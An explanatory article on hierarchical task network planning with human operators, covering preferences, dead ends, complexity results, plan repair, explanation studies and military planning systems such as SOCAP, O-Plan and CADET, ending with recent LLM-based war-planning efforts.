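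The researchers decided against writing such preferences into the methods because the same payment step can appear under many tasks, and a traveller may want a different card for each. Keeping preferences separate also lets people with different preferences share one library.

A formula then turns violated preferences into a score, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. Suppose the dispatcher adds one point for every minute the move takes, 40 points for taking patients by road and 20 for using a second aircraft. The move can't start before 9:30, and the noon deadline is a hard constraint.

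| Plan | Minutes | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Air, two aircraft | 105 | 20 | 125 |
| Air, one aircraft | 155 | 0 | Excluded: arrives at 12:05 |

The planner picks Air with two aircraft. If she had set the penalty for the second aircraft at 50 points instead of 20, that plan would have scored 155 and the planner would have picked Road. The choice changes at a penalty of 45 points. By entering 20, she has in effect decided that avoiding a second aircraft is worth twenty minutes of travel, though she may never have thought about it that way. McDermott's operator had the same difficulty with the penalty on C-5As.

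If a person scores their preferences with numbers, the program can rank plans that advice treats as equally good. A planner given only the advice "don't use the road" may return any plan that obeys it, including a wasteful one. Sohrabi and colleagues use branch-and-bound search, which keeps the best plan found so far and abandons partial plans that can't beat it. At least one of their search strategies consistently found plans as good as or better than those of SGPlan5, which won the preference tracks of the 2006 International Planning Competition. But the plan with the best (lowest) score may not be the one the person wants if the numbers they entered don't reflect their preferences.

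The user also has to enter these numbers before planning begins. Before searching, the program rewrites the problem to add bookkeeping steps that record which of the relevant methods it has applied. If the dispatcher decides after seeing the plan that using the second aircraft should carry a 50-point penalty, she has to run a new search, and the new plan may share little with the old one. With Myers's later advice system, she could add "use only one aircraft" and keep the parts of the plan that this advice didn't affect.

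### Two patients who should not fly

The doctor at the clinic knows that two of the sixty have collapsed lungs and should not fly. A numerical preference would be a poor way to enter this, because the program would still fly them if that saved enough minutes. In PDDL3 she would need a hard constraint instead, which the language also allows. She could also sketch a step in which a truck drives them to the port, but then she would have to know that the road is usable, and she would be choosing a means of transport when she only wanted to rule one out.

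Advice fits her case best. She can give it in one sentence, and because role advice can name individuals, the library doesn't need a category for collapsed lungs. The library must record passengers by name, though. If it treats the sixty passengers as a single group, the program can't tell which flights her advice concerns.

Every method that involves flying also needs the right label. Myers argues that labeling mistakes matter less than mistakes in the methods themselves, because wrong labels don't change which plans are legal. At worst, she writes, the program may miss the plan that best fits the advice or offer less variety. But if somebody added a helicopter method to the library and forgot to label it "air", the program could put the two patients on the helicopter and report that it had followed the doctor's advice.

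Labelling methods also takes work. Myers suggests requiring method authors to say how methods differ whenever several apply to the same task, so that labels accumulate as the library grows. The language for giving advice needs upkeep too. SRI built an editor that accepted advice in a restricted form of English, but its grammar was tied to one military exercise, so the team had to change the geography and extend the grammar to use it in another. An operator can therefore give advice in one sentence only because other people have already labelled the methods and written the grammar, and they had to guess which distinctions she would care about.

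## What happens when the operator's choice cannot work?

A method can fit the operator's advice and pass every check when she picks it, yet prove impossible once the program works out the details. Suppose the bridge near the clinic is closed, and at 9:30 the dispatcher picks Air with two aircraft. Both are available and the last group would arrive at 11:15, so the program flags nothing. But if refuelling is a compound task that nobody has expanded yet, the plan could still fail at that step.

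### A dead end three levels down

Refuelling consists of getting fuel to the airstrip and pumping it into the aircraft. The library has two methods for getting the fuel. One draws it from the airstrip's tank, but the plan already reserves all of that fuel for a medicine flight that afternoon. The other brings it from a depot by tanker, but the tanker has to cross the closed bridge. Air therefore fails for the same reason as Road, but the failure appears only three levels below the move. The plan became a dead end as soon as she picked Air, because no further choices could complete it.

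A library author might try to prevent this by attaching preconditions to compound tasks, so that a warning appears as soon as the task enters the plan. Bercher, Höller and colleagues survey the proposed rules for such preconditions in *More than a Name?*. Under the weakest rule, if a compound task declares a precondition, each of its methods must contain a step with that same precondition. A method may still need things that the task doesn't declare, so "Refuel" could declare "aircraft on the ground" and leave out "bridge open". The rule wouldn't let the author add "bridge open" either, because drawing fuel from the tank doesn't require it.

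Bercher and colleagues prove that whichever of these rules a library follows, even a stricter one, no program can decide for every planning problem whether it has a solution.

### What the program can do about it

Once the program has found the dead end, it can respond in several ways.

| Response | At the clinic | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the choice | Disable Air in the menu | The dispatcher may know of fuel that the program doesn't |
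| Backtrack and explain | Take Air out of the plan and report that no fuel can reach the airstrip | She loses the work she did after choosing Air |
| Repair | Keep Air and postpone the medicine flight, which frees the fuel in the tank | The medicines may matter more than the program assumes |
| Continue and mark the violation | Keep Air and flag the tanker's drive | The plan fails unless somebody reopens the bridge |

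Planning programs have handled unworkable choices differently. PASSAT lets the operator continue despite a warning, while CADET, a planner for army staffs, did not backtrack. MAPGEN reported a nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold. In the clinic example, the nogood would contain the choice of Air, the medicine flight's claim on the tank and the closed bridge. Removing any one of them would solve the fuel problem, and the dispatcher is better placed than the program to choose which one to remove.

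Programs backtrack routinely, but people find it unpleasant. Suppose the dispatcher made three more decisions after picking Air, each with four options, before anyone expanded the refuelling task. A planner that undoes the latest decision first would take her through all 64 combinations before it undid her choice of Air. Nothdurft, Behnke and colleagues (2015), in *The Interplay of User-Centered Dialog Systems and AI Planning*, expected users to find this frustrating and to conclude that the system was incompetent.

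When a person is involved, Nothdurft and colleagues' system still keeps refining the plan on the screen, because the alternatives can be more confusing. Many planners jump to whichever unfinished plan looks most promising, so an operator may choose a method and next see a plan that has nothing to do with it. To reduce backtracking, the program explores each option in the background while the user reads the menu, and disables any option that it proves cannot lead to a solution. The user may already be considering that option by then, and the researchers thought that removing it without notice would be confusing.

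Background search can't catch every dead end because, as Behnke and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper on dinner planning, a planner often can't determine in time, or at all, whether an unfinished plan has a solution. They also show why a planner shouldn't always do exactly what the user asks. In their example, a cook tells the planner to replace a cream sauce with one based on stock, but making fresh stock would delay the dinner. Simply swapping the sauces would make the plan fail, so a better planner would also add a trip to buy stock. If the cook had only rejected the cream sauce, the planner could also have proposed a béchamel, which stays closer to the original plan.

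### How hard is it to check one change?

A program must determine whether a changed plan would still be valid before it can sensibly refuse, backtrack or repair. This is easy in classical planning, which has actions with preconditions and effects but no methods. If the dispatcher wants to add a baggage check to a sequence of 40 actions, the program can try it in each of the 41 positions and check the whole plan each time. The work is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the plan's size.

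An HTN planner must also check that the library's methods could have generated the new plan. The extra action might require a completely different set of methods that also produces the other 40 actions. Behnke and colleagues proved in 2016 that adding, removing or replacing one action is NP-complete in HTN planning.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Here the proof would list the methods that generate the plan. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves them quickly in every case.

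The proof for adding an action relies on an earlier result, that it is NP-complete to decide whether a library can generate a given plan. The proof starts with any executable plan P and a library whose top-level task is M. It introduces an action X with no preconditions or effects, and a new top-level task with two methods, one that produces exactly P and one that produces M together with X. The first method makes P a valid plan. Since X appears only alongside M, the planner may add X to P exactly when M's own methods can generate P. A fast test for additions would therefore also be a fast test for whether a library can generate a plan. That problem stays NP-complete even without preconditions or ordering constraints, when only the number of times each action occurs matters.

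The same paper covers broader requests:

| The operator's request | Difficulty in HTN planning |
|---|---|
| Add, remove or replace one action | NP-complete |
| Put one action before another and change nothing else | NP-complete |
| Put one action before another, with at most k changes to the plan | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Complete a sketch, if no task can reappear among its own subtasks | NEXPTIME-complete |
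| Complete a sketch, with any library | Strictly semi-decidable |
| Find a plan without the vetoed actions | Strictly semi-decidable |

NEXPTIME is like NP except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. No polynomial algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem. Sketches fall into this class when the library is acyclic, meaning that no task can reappear among its own subtasks. Plans are then finite but can be enormous. If every method has ten subtasks and the hierarchy is five levels deep, one task can expand into 100,000 actions.

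Without that restriction, plans have no maximum size. For example, a method might replace "move the group" with "fly twelve people, then move the rest of the group". For a strictly semi-decidable problem, a program can generate valid plans and will eventually find a suitable one if it exists. If none exists, the program may run for ever, and no general test can determine when to stop it. Every plan fits an empty sketch, so deciding whether an empty sketch has a completion is the same as deciding whether any plan exists, which is already undecidable.

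Vetoes don't make finding a plan any harder, because a planner can delete the vetoed actions from the library and plan as usual. Sketches need only slightly more work. Behnke and colleagues modify each sketched task to record when it has occurred, and they add a final action that requires all of these records. Any ordinary HTN planner can then complete the sketch, even in libraries that Myers's 1997 algorithm could not handle.

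These results describe the worst case as problems grow, but an operator's problem may be small. Twelve compound tasks with three methods each give 531,441 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Forty such tasks give about 12 quintillion. Behnke and colleagues also point out that the third request in the table is hard mainly because k can be huge. An operator who asks for a small change would rarely accept more than about ten other changes, and with k that low the problem may be manageable.

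The result for reordering depends on how a valid plan is defined. A plan needs only one workable order to be valid, so a new constraint can rule that order out and force the program to look for another. If every permitted order had to work, the check would take polynomial time. Bercher and colleagues use that stricter definition in *More than a Name?*.

For undecidable requests, Behnke and colleagues recommend that a planner switch to a decidable question after a certain time. If the program can't determine within ten seconds whether any plan avoids the bridge, it could look for one that differs from the current plan in at most five places. The dispatcher would need to know which question the program had answered, because even if no plan with five or fewer changes works, one with more changes might.

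### Rule or guideline?

Much of this difficulty disappears if the program checks only whether people can execute the changed plan. Adding an action would then be as easy as in classical planning. Behnke and colleagues rejected this option, which treats the hierarchy only as a guide for the search. They hold that a changed plan must still follow from the methods.

They argue that methods can express constraints that preconditions can't. Suppose one method replaces the task "run the shuttle" with an outbound flight, the same task again, and a return flight, while a second method ends the repetition. Every plan then has equal numbers of outbound and return flights. Preconditions that refer to a fixed set of true-or-false facts can't enforce this for every possible number of flights, because they can't count without limit. A planner that ignored the hierarchy could therefore leave an aircraft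 stranded without violating any precondition.

PASSAT's designers, by contrast, let people depart from the library's methods because they expect libraries to be incomplete. The 2017 paper by Behnke and colleagues cites a principle from automation research that supports this, which is that people must be able to redirect a system easily when conditions change. An operator restricted to the library's methods can't do that if she needs a change its authors never foresaw.

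Each side is right about some methods. A program should flag the problem if the dispatcher leaves out the baggage weighing that regulations require, but it should accept her choice if she splits the group between road and air. Unless somebody has recorded why a method was written the way it was, the program can't distinguish a restriction that regulations require from an oversight by the method's author.

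*User-Centered Planning*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, describes a form of planning that can allow tasks to be inserted into a plan without coming from any method. Library authors can then leave the hierarchy incomplete and let the planner fill the gaps. This would let the dispatcher add a truck to Air, but it wouldn't give her the plan she wants, because insertion can't remove tasks. Air would still require all five flights even if thirty people had already left by road.

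### Repairing a plan that has already started

The same dispute arises when a plan fails during execution. Suppose the bridge is open and the crews finish refuelling at 10:00, but fog then closes the airstrip. If the dispatcher switches to Road, everyone can reach the port by 11:50, ten minutes before the ship sails. But no method for the move produces the sequence of refuelling, briefing the drivers and driving, so the repair is invalid under the strict definition.

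Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, show that three recent algorithms, Rewrite, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, use three different definitions of a repair. Rewrite requires the whole plan, including the actions already carried out, to follow from the methods. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER retry the failed task from the current state, so they would accept the switch to Road. Rewrite can also find repairs that the other two miss, because it can reinterpret completed actions as the start of a different method.

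The researchers tested the algorithms on standard planning problems, adding one random disturbance to each plan. In a satellite domain, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, while Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at its target. Rewrite could not simply calibrate it again, because every method follows a calibration with an observation. No valid plan therefore has two calibrations without an observation between them, so Rewrite had to report failure.

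Repair under the strict definition works better when the library includes a way to recover. In a manufacturing domain, the researchers added an action that resets an interrupted order, because many disturbances would otherwise have made the problems unsolvable. Rewrite and SHOPFixer then both solved every problem. Preconditions also limited the choice of actions in that domain more than methods did, so there were fewer structural rules for a repair to break.

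Retrying can also be risky. Suppose Air begins with a sedative for anxious patients, and the fog arrives after they have taken it. Restarting Air would give them a second dose. Rewrite would reject this because no method contains two doses. The permissive algorithms would allow it unless somebody had written a precondition against it.

The tests also show that an undecidable problem can still be answered quickly in practice. Rewrite found no repair for 99 problems about planetary rovers. It proved that 97 of them had no repair by its definition and reached its five-minute limit on only two. SHOPFixer failed on 35, including three timeouts, and IPyHOPPER failed on 97, including 78 timeouts. However, these were benchmark problems, and five minutes is a long time for a dispatcher to wait.

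An operator also has to recognize the repaired plan. Bercher and colleagues explain in *User-Centered Planning* that planning again from scratch may produce a plan so different that it confuses people and reduces their trust. A repair tends to keep more of the old plan but can take more computation and miss a better solution. Their planner plans from scratch but requires the new plan to begin with the steps already completed, in the same order. It then inserts an artificial action whose effect is the unexpected change, such as the fog, and plans onwards from there. As in Rewrite, the whole plan must follow from the methods.

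If the library keeps rejecting sensible plans, somebody should correct it. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) cites one paper on how hard such corrections are to compute and another on correcting libraries with missing actions. A plan the dispatcher wrote by hand could serve as a test case for a correction. But a tool that changed the library to accept every rejected plan would also allow flights on which nobody weighed the baggage, so a person would still have to approve each change.

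### Explaining why a step is there

When a program changes a plan, the operator may want to know why it now contains a particular step. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, generate an answer by tracing two kinds of link. A causal link connects a step that makes a fact true with a later step that needs it, as refuelling makes "aircraft fuelled" true for the first flight. A decomposition link connects a step with the parent task it helps carry out.

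The program treats the tasks that the user originally asked for as necessary, along with any stated goals. It then applies two rules:

CR(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

DR(s, m, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

The first line covers causal links, making step s necessary if it supplies a fact p that a necessary step s′ needs. The second covers parent tasks, making s necessary if method m introduced it as part of a necessary task s′.

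Suppose the dispatcher asks why the crews must pump fuel. Pumping makes the aircraft ready for the first flight, which is part of Air, and Air carries out the move that somebody requested. In the researchers' example, a phone user asks why she must open her photo album. Opening it lets her select a picture, and she needs a selected picture to press "send by e-mail", which is part of her task of sending the picture.

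A similar proof can explain why one step comes before another, for instance because the later step needs something the earlier one provides. The program can also move causal links up to parent tasks, so that an experienced user reads "obtain a picture" instead of every button press. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* software turns such proofs into English or German.

Finding an explanation is easier than choosing a good one, since almost any chain of links leads back to the original task. Seegebarth and colleagues tested a plan with 26 primitive actions and 21 compound tasks, allowing two seconds for each of these 47 steps. The program found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, averaging 961, and found all of them for 37 steps. The researchers did not determine which explanation a person would prefer.

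"Necessary" here also means only that this plan needs the step, though another plan might not. When the program blocks the dispatcher's choice, she is more likely to ask "Why can't I use this method?", which Bercher and colleagues list as future work in *User-Centered Planning*.

### What users made of explanations and dead ends

Researchers at Ulm tested whether explanations help people, with mixed results. In a 2014 study, *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, Bercher, Biundo and colleagues asked 59 people to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. Everyone followed the same on-screen instructions, but only 30 people also saw two explanations of why a step was necessary.

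The researchers expected the explanations to make people more confident that they had connected everything correctly. Average confidence was slightly lower with explanations (4.50 out of 5) than without them (4.66), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both averages were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also suggest that people had little need for reasons when they could just switch the equipment on, and that unrequested explanations may have annoyed or unsettled them. Some participants said they were certain of their work even though they had forgotten to connect some cables.

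Nothing went wrong with the plan in that study. Nothdurft and colleagues looked at what happens when something does. Their experiment had 104 participants, who planned strength-training workouts by choosing exercises from menus. The researchers report 82 usable participants in four groups:

- 25 people learned that their earlier choices would not work and that they had to choose again.
- 18 people had to choose again too, but the system also explained why: water damage had closed the gym, so they needed exercises they could do at home.
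- 18 people saw a notice before the menu that the system had disabled some options.
- 21 people saw that notice on the menu itself.

People who had to choose again rated the system clearly higher when they were given the explanation. On a five-point scale, their average ratings with and without it were 3.56 and 2.80 for reliability, 3.44 and 2.40 for understandability, and 3.28 and 2.75 for technical competence. The printed statistics for reliability and understandability correspond to 59 people, but the two groups contained only 43, so the exact significance of those differences is doubtful. The statistics for technical competence match the group sizes, and that difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

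Among the three groups that received no explanation, people rated the system most reliable when the notice came before the menu and least reliable when they had to redo their choices. They found the system easiest to understand when the notice was on the menu, perhaps because they could see which options it referred to.

The two studies are compatible if people value an explanation mainly after a program has overturned their decision. But they used different tasks and measures, and the explanation in the gym study was a plausible event, a water leak, rather than a chain of causal links. That explanation also shifts blame away from the system, which may account for part of the improvement. Neither study measured whether explanations led to better plans. Nothdurft and colleagues recommend disabling options that cannot work in advance and explaining why, but none of their four groups received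 that combination.

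## How well did it work in military planning?

Military staffs plan operations in which people may die, so a bad plan can do far more harm than in the Ulm studies, where people were connecting a television or choosing exercises. The American military paid for much of the research on letting operators choose methods. Three of the planning systems it funded divided the work between people and software in different ways. SOCAP offered officers a menu of methods at every level of a campaign plan, and O-Plan let a company commander compare whole options and pick repairs. CADET had no menu of methods, but it is the only one of the three whose developers published a comparison with human staffs.

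### A campaign plan, level by level

SRI built SOCAP (System for Operations Crisis Action Planning) in the early 1990s to help a joint staff draft a campaign during a crisis. In *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning*, Wilkins and Desimone (1993) call it a prototype. It combined SIPE-2, a hierarchical planner that David Wilkins had developed at SRI, with a map display and a library of military methods. The methods came from a staff-college exercise about defending a country against its neighbours.

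*Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski, 1996), the project's final report, describes five levels of planning, which the operator worked through from the top down. The operator first picked a type of mission, such as a show of force or a full defence. The program then added a goal for each enemy threat, and the operator chose an operation to counter it, the forces to use and where to send them. The remaining levels covered the movement of those forces, including intermediate stops and travel times.

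For each goal, the user could ask for a list of methods that would achieve it. If the plan needed an infantry brigade, she could ask which brigades met the constraints. According to Desimone, in *SOCAP*, she could make all, some or none of these choices. The program checked the plan for consistency at the end of each level.

In the version that SRI demonstrated in 1992, those checks handled time poorly. SIPE-2 did not represent how long an action takes. Skidmore, in *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, notes that a plan could contain one operation dated 24 and another dated 26 with no ordering between them. SIPE-2 could therefore report that two operations were competing for the same resource when they would have used it at different times. SRI later added Tachyon, a program that worked out the consequences of times and durations after each level.

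A menu of methods also couldn't make up for dividing the problem poorly. SOCAP gave every enemy threat its own goal and friendly unit. A commander might prefer to send one larger unit against several small enemy forces that were close together, but SOCAP had no general way to merge the goals. Desimone considered writing a method for each way of grouping threats and judged it impractical for large problems. Five threats can be grouped in 52 ways, and ten in 115,975. The dispatcher who wanted to split her sixty people between road and air had a similar problem. Most of the military planners who saw SOCAP asked how they could write or update methods themselves, which Desimone listed as an open research issue.

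SRI demonstrated SOCAP at US Central Command and the Pentagon in January 1992. The system was linked to DART, a tool that tested whether transport could deliver the forces on time. When DART found a problem, the team showed that a change high up in the campaign plan could fix it. The plans had 100 to 200 actions at the most detailed level, but by then SRI had tested SOCAP on only one scenario. Bienkowski writes that the demonstrations showed feasibility "but not the operational effectiveness" of the approach.

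Skidmore, who worked at the Air Force laboratory that co-sponsored the project, reported that the military then had no program in operational use that generated plans. Such programs were complex and slow, she wrote, and officers wanted to be in charge of the planning. The command responsible for military transport was already using DART daily, however. DART helped people edit and test deployment plans but left them to decide what the plans should contain. This difference may be because officers more readily accept a program that checks their choices than one that makes them, though it may also be because moving cargo is easier to model than fighting.

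### The colonel and the black box

In the last phase of the project, SRI connected SOCAP to a tool that Air Force officers used to write air campaign plans. An officer entered objectives, such as disrupting enemy transport, and SOCAP automatically generated alternative sets of tasks for each one. The officer then chose among them. If a choice conflicted with the consequences of an earlier one, the program displayed a warning and ignored the later choice, even if it mattered more to the officer.

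SRI showed the combined system to two officers from the tool's user group in March 1995. One of them, Colonel Bob Plebanek, found the program's actions hard to follow and was uncomfortable about handing control to a "black box". He wanted to know what criteria it used and what each alternative would cost. Bienkowski had the impression that an automatic planner would be acceptable if it explained its decisions to people in military terms and let them override the ones they disliked. PASSAT's designers at SRI later made the same complaint as Plebanek about planning software in general.

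The project set out to find out how good SOCAP's plans were compared with a human planner's. A proper comparison would have required far more military knowledge in the library than the contract allowed, and no tool existed for scoring the plans. The team therefore relied on the reactions of a few officers.

### A company commander's options

O-Plan is an Edinburgh planner whose 1994 design let people and the program share decisions about methods. *Using AI Planning Technology for Army Small Unit Operations*, by Tate, Levine and colleagues, describes a later application designed for an Army company of about four platoons fighting in a town. The paper's scenario uses a training site of around forty buildings at Fort Benning, Georgia, where a hostile force is holding civilians in the central buildings.

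The company commander used menus to set objectives, resources and time limits, and could add constraints. A second user, the planner, set how much the program could decide for itself, generated alternatives and chose which ones to send to the commander. The commander then compared them in a table of simple evaluations. The Army's procedures made the methods easier to collect, because they often give several ways to do a task and the situation that suits each one.

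Once the operation began, O-Plan used causal links to identify events that affected the plan. For example, it would not alert the commander to a landslide on a road that nobody intended to use. In the demonstration, someone reports a minefield and barbed wire on Platoon 4's route to a building. The program highlights the movements that the obstacles block and lists ways to clear a path. It leaves out Bangalore torpedoes, explosive tubes for blasting through obstacles, because no unit in the operation has any. The commander picks a repair from the list, and the program adds the new actions to the plan.

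This is a good use of a short menu, since a commander near the enemy has little time to consider a long one. But the battlefield was simulated, and the user typed in the unexpected events. Army experts helped set the requirements and checked that the scenario was realistic, which is evidence that the options were sensible. Tate and colleagues did not compare commanders who used O-Plan with commanders who planned without it. Like SOCAP, the application was still a demonstration when its developers described it.

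### CADET's single recipe for each task

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, began in 1996 at a company called Carnegie Group. It automated the step in which an Army staff turns a commander's outline into a detailed schedule. This step normally takes a few officers two to eight hours. They record the schedule in a synchronization matrix, a large table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, logistics and intelligence down the side.

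In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe how CADET expanded an officer's outline into a detailed plan. The officer entered 2 to 20 high-level tasks, including what the enemy was likely to do, and CADET produced up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

The program built the plan in increments of about 10 to 20 activities, roughly 5% of the total. It picked the most urgent or most tightly constrained activity, broke it down, worked out the effects on timing, and assigned units to the new activities. It also estimated routes, losses and supplies as it went. Kott and colleagues found that much larger or smaller increments produced worse plans. With a moderate increment, the program could take account of earlier decisions without committing too far ahead.

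Each class of activity had only one expansion procedure. For example, the procedure for laying a minefield with artillery adds a move if the guns are out of range of the site. It adds a full resupply if the unit is low on both ammunition and fuel, or refuelling if it is low on fuel alone. The same procedure can therefore produce different subtasks, but the program selects them by rules, without offering the officer a choice. As printed, the rules add no resupply for a unit that has plenty of fuel but no mines. This may be a slip in a simplified example, but an officer could discover such a gap only by noticing that something was missing from the finished plan.

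An earlier paper, *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* by Ground, Kott and Budd, describes a task as having several methods, with the choice depending on which country's forces would carry out the task. Even there, the program normally chose the method.

Officers also controlled CADET by writing the outline, deciding how far to expand it at a time, and editing the result. They could change some of the rules in a point-and-click editor, without programming. But the program still had to interpret what they entered. Ground and colleagues found that when officers said two attacks should start together, they usually meant that both units should make contact with the enemy at the same time. If one unit is 20 minutes from the enemy and the other is 50, setting off together would mean making contact half an hour apart. CADET therefore stored which moment officers meant by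 the "start" of each kind of activity.

CADET could also add things the officer hadn't thought of. When one brigade passes through another's lines, both are vulnerable to artillery. CADET looked for enemy guns within range, added a possible bombardment to the plan, and then added tasks to locate the guns and fire back. It stopped there because planning further reactions produced a lot of detail about events that might never happen. In work on surveillance drones, CADET showed officers that they were allowing too little time for refuelling and maintenance between flights, and so overestimating how continuously they could watch a target.

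### Infeasible plans in full view

When CADET found that a unit would arrive late or run out of supplies, it usually completed the plan anyway, highlighted the violations and left the officer to deal with them.

Kott and colleagues had practical reasons for avoiding backtracking. Officers often knew a workaround that the program could not represent, or were willing to accept the risk, and they could judge this better when they saw the whole plan. Because both sides in a battle do everything they can to win, the best plan may also be one that operates at its limits. Many violations also pointed to a fault in the commander's outline, which the program should not rewrite.

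This approach preserves the officer's choices, but it relies on someone reading and understanding the warnings. Later parts of the plan can also depend on a step that won't work. If a supply convoy can't arrive in time, an attack scheduled after it may be unrealistic even if nothing about the attack is highlighted.

CADET also let officers pause after every ten or so subtasks and make changes before continuing. Typically they did this only a few times. Once they knew the program and trusted its conclusions, they had it generate the whole plan and then edited it.

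Kott and colleagues give no figures for this, and another possible reason for the switch is that waiting 20 seconds for the complete plan was much easier than reviewing it in stages. A plan of 500 actions could involve about 50 pauses, and at each one the officer would see a batch of new activities with no alternative methods to choose from. The switch therefore shows only that officers didn't find it worthwhile to approve CADET's work in small pieces. They might still have used a choice between different ways of doing a task.

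### The blind grading

To test the quality of the plans, Kott and colleagues took five brigade-sized offensive operations from past Army exercises, along with the original outlines and the matrices that staffs had drawn up by hand. They ran CADET on the same outlines, and a retired Army officer then changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries.

The researchers worried that judges might be biased for or against computers, so they prepared each matrix in two styles, one that looked handmade and one that looked machine-made, without changing the content. For example, they added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's matrices and removed them from some of the staffs'. This produced 20 packages. Nine judges, mostly active-duty colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four packages each without being told how they were made. No judge saw the same operation twice. A grade of 5 meant the quality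 was typical of current Army work.

CADET's plans received an average grade of 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. CADET's average was higher in two of the five scenarios, lower in two and tied in one. Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET worked much faster without any loss of quality.

The experiment was too small to establish that. Nine judges grading four packages each gives 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. The standard error of the difference is therefore about

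2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

and the 95% interval extends about 1.3 points either way. CADET's plans might really have been 1.5 points worse than the staffs', or 1.1 points better. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 120 gradings a side. Even the figure of 1.3 is probably too optimistic, because it treats the gradings as independent when each judge supplied four of them and there were only five operations.

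The effect of presentation roughly indicates how noisy the grades were. Kott and colleagues report averages for the undisguised plans, and the averages for the disguised plans can be estimated from their other figures.

| Who made the plan | How it looked | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Handmade | 3.9 |
| Human staff | Machine-made | About 5.0 |
| CADET, lightly edited | Machine-made | 4.4 |
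| CADET, lightly edited | Handmade | About 4.0 |

The staffs' plans scored about a point higher after somebody had tidied them up without changing their content. That is five times the overall difference between CADET and the staffs. With only about nine gradings in each row, this increase could easily be chance, but so could CADET's half-point lead among the undisguised plans. Some judges also strongly disliked the size and detail of CADET's matrices. They seemed to assume that human officers had wasted time producing them.

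The evidence on speed is stronger. Each CADET plan took less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review and editing, or 0.4 person-hours in total. The researchers had no records of how long the original staffs took, so they estimated 16 person-hours, based on four or five officers working for three to four hours. By that estimate, CADET was about 40 times faster, well short of the "almost two orders of magnitude" that Kott and colleagues describe.

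The 0.4 hours also leaves out the time to enter the outline, on the assumption that a modern headquarters would receive it digitally. If entering it took one officer an hour, CADET would still be about 11 times faster.

### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tried CADET with officers who had to produce their own outlines. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, report on the trial, which combined CADET with tools for drawing and describing a course of action. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part, all with at least 11 years of service and none with a technical background. (The later paper by Kott and colleagues puts eight officers on each team, but the original report describes two groups of four.)

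The officers trained for four hours on the first day. On the second, one group planned an operation with the software while the other planned it by hand. They swapped roles on the third day and worked on a similar operation. Each group had to outline three courses of action and produce a detailed matrix for the best one.

The groups using CADET edited only 10–15% of the entries in its matrix. Their plans had roughly the same estimated friendly losses and mission completion time as the manual plans. Rasch and colleagues judged that CADET could save several hours in the detailed analysis, where it could reuse what the officers had already entered. It didn't necessarily save time in entering the outline.

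Rasch and colleagues took the small number of edits to mean that the officers agreed with the rest of the plan. But they also found that the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, even though it used a standard Army format. It was unusually large and detailed, and the researchers suggest that such a table works better as shorthand for one's own thinking than as a way to explain it to others. The trial doesn't show whether the officers left entries alone because they were right or because they were hard to follow. Planting a few deliberate errors in the matrix would have helped to find out.

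The officers also wanted their edits to the detailed plan to update the commander's outline. For example, if they changed the timing of an attack in the matrix, the drawing and written statement would change too. The software couldn't do this, so the outline and the detailed plan could no longer match after an edit.

Before the trial, some people feared that such software would make plans more predictable to an enemy. Rasch and colleagues found no evidence of this and pointed out that officers could still draw any manoeuvre they liked. That is a fair point about the outline, but nobody in the trial tried to predict the plans as an enemy would. An enemy might still predict details from CADET's fixed procedures, such as where artillery would move or when units would resupply.

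The researchers did not claim statistical significance. There were too few sessions, the groups' personalities may have affected the results, and swapping roles introduced further differences. For instance, one group used the software the day after its training, while the other had to remember its training for an extra day. Developers of the software helped write both this report and the one on the blind grading. The two studies provide good evidence that CADET saved staff time, but much weaker evidence that its plans were as good.

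### Planning assistants in 2025 and 2026

CADET's developers expected officers to use it routinely in the field, on portable computers. Other Army and DARPA projects adopted it as a component, but military planning as a whole changed slowly. The U.S. Army's *All According to Plan* describes planning techniques as stalled since the millennium and staffs as still dependent on disorganized emails and document files.

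The Pentagon is now trying again with large language models. *AI for war plans* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI in March 2025 to lead a prototype called Thunderforge, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The first users are to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One (2025), the intended uses include developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and strategic assessment. These overlap heavily with what SOCAP was meant to do.

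It is much less clear what a staff officer using Thunderforge can choose or veto. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". If officers propose the courses of action and the agents work out the details, the work is divided much as it is in CADET. If the agents also propose them, officers may be left to approve or reject finished plans. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes a promise of "decision support tools" and "automated workflows", which fits either arrangement. There seems to be no public account of whether an officer can rule out one way of doing a task and have the program enforce that throughout the plan, or of what happens when her choice violates a constraint. There also seem to be no published results from a trial with planners.

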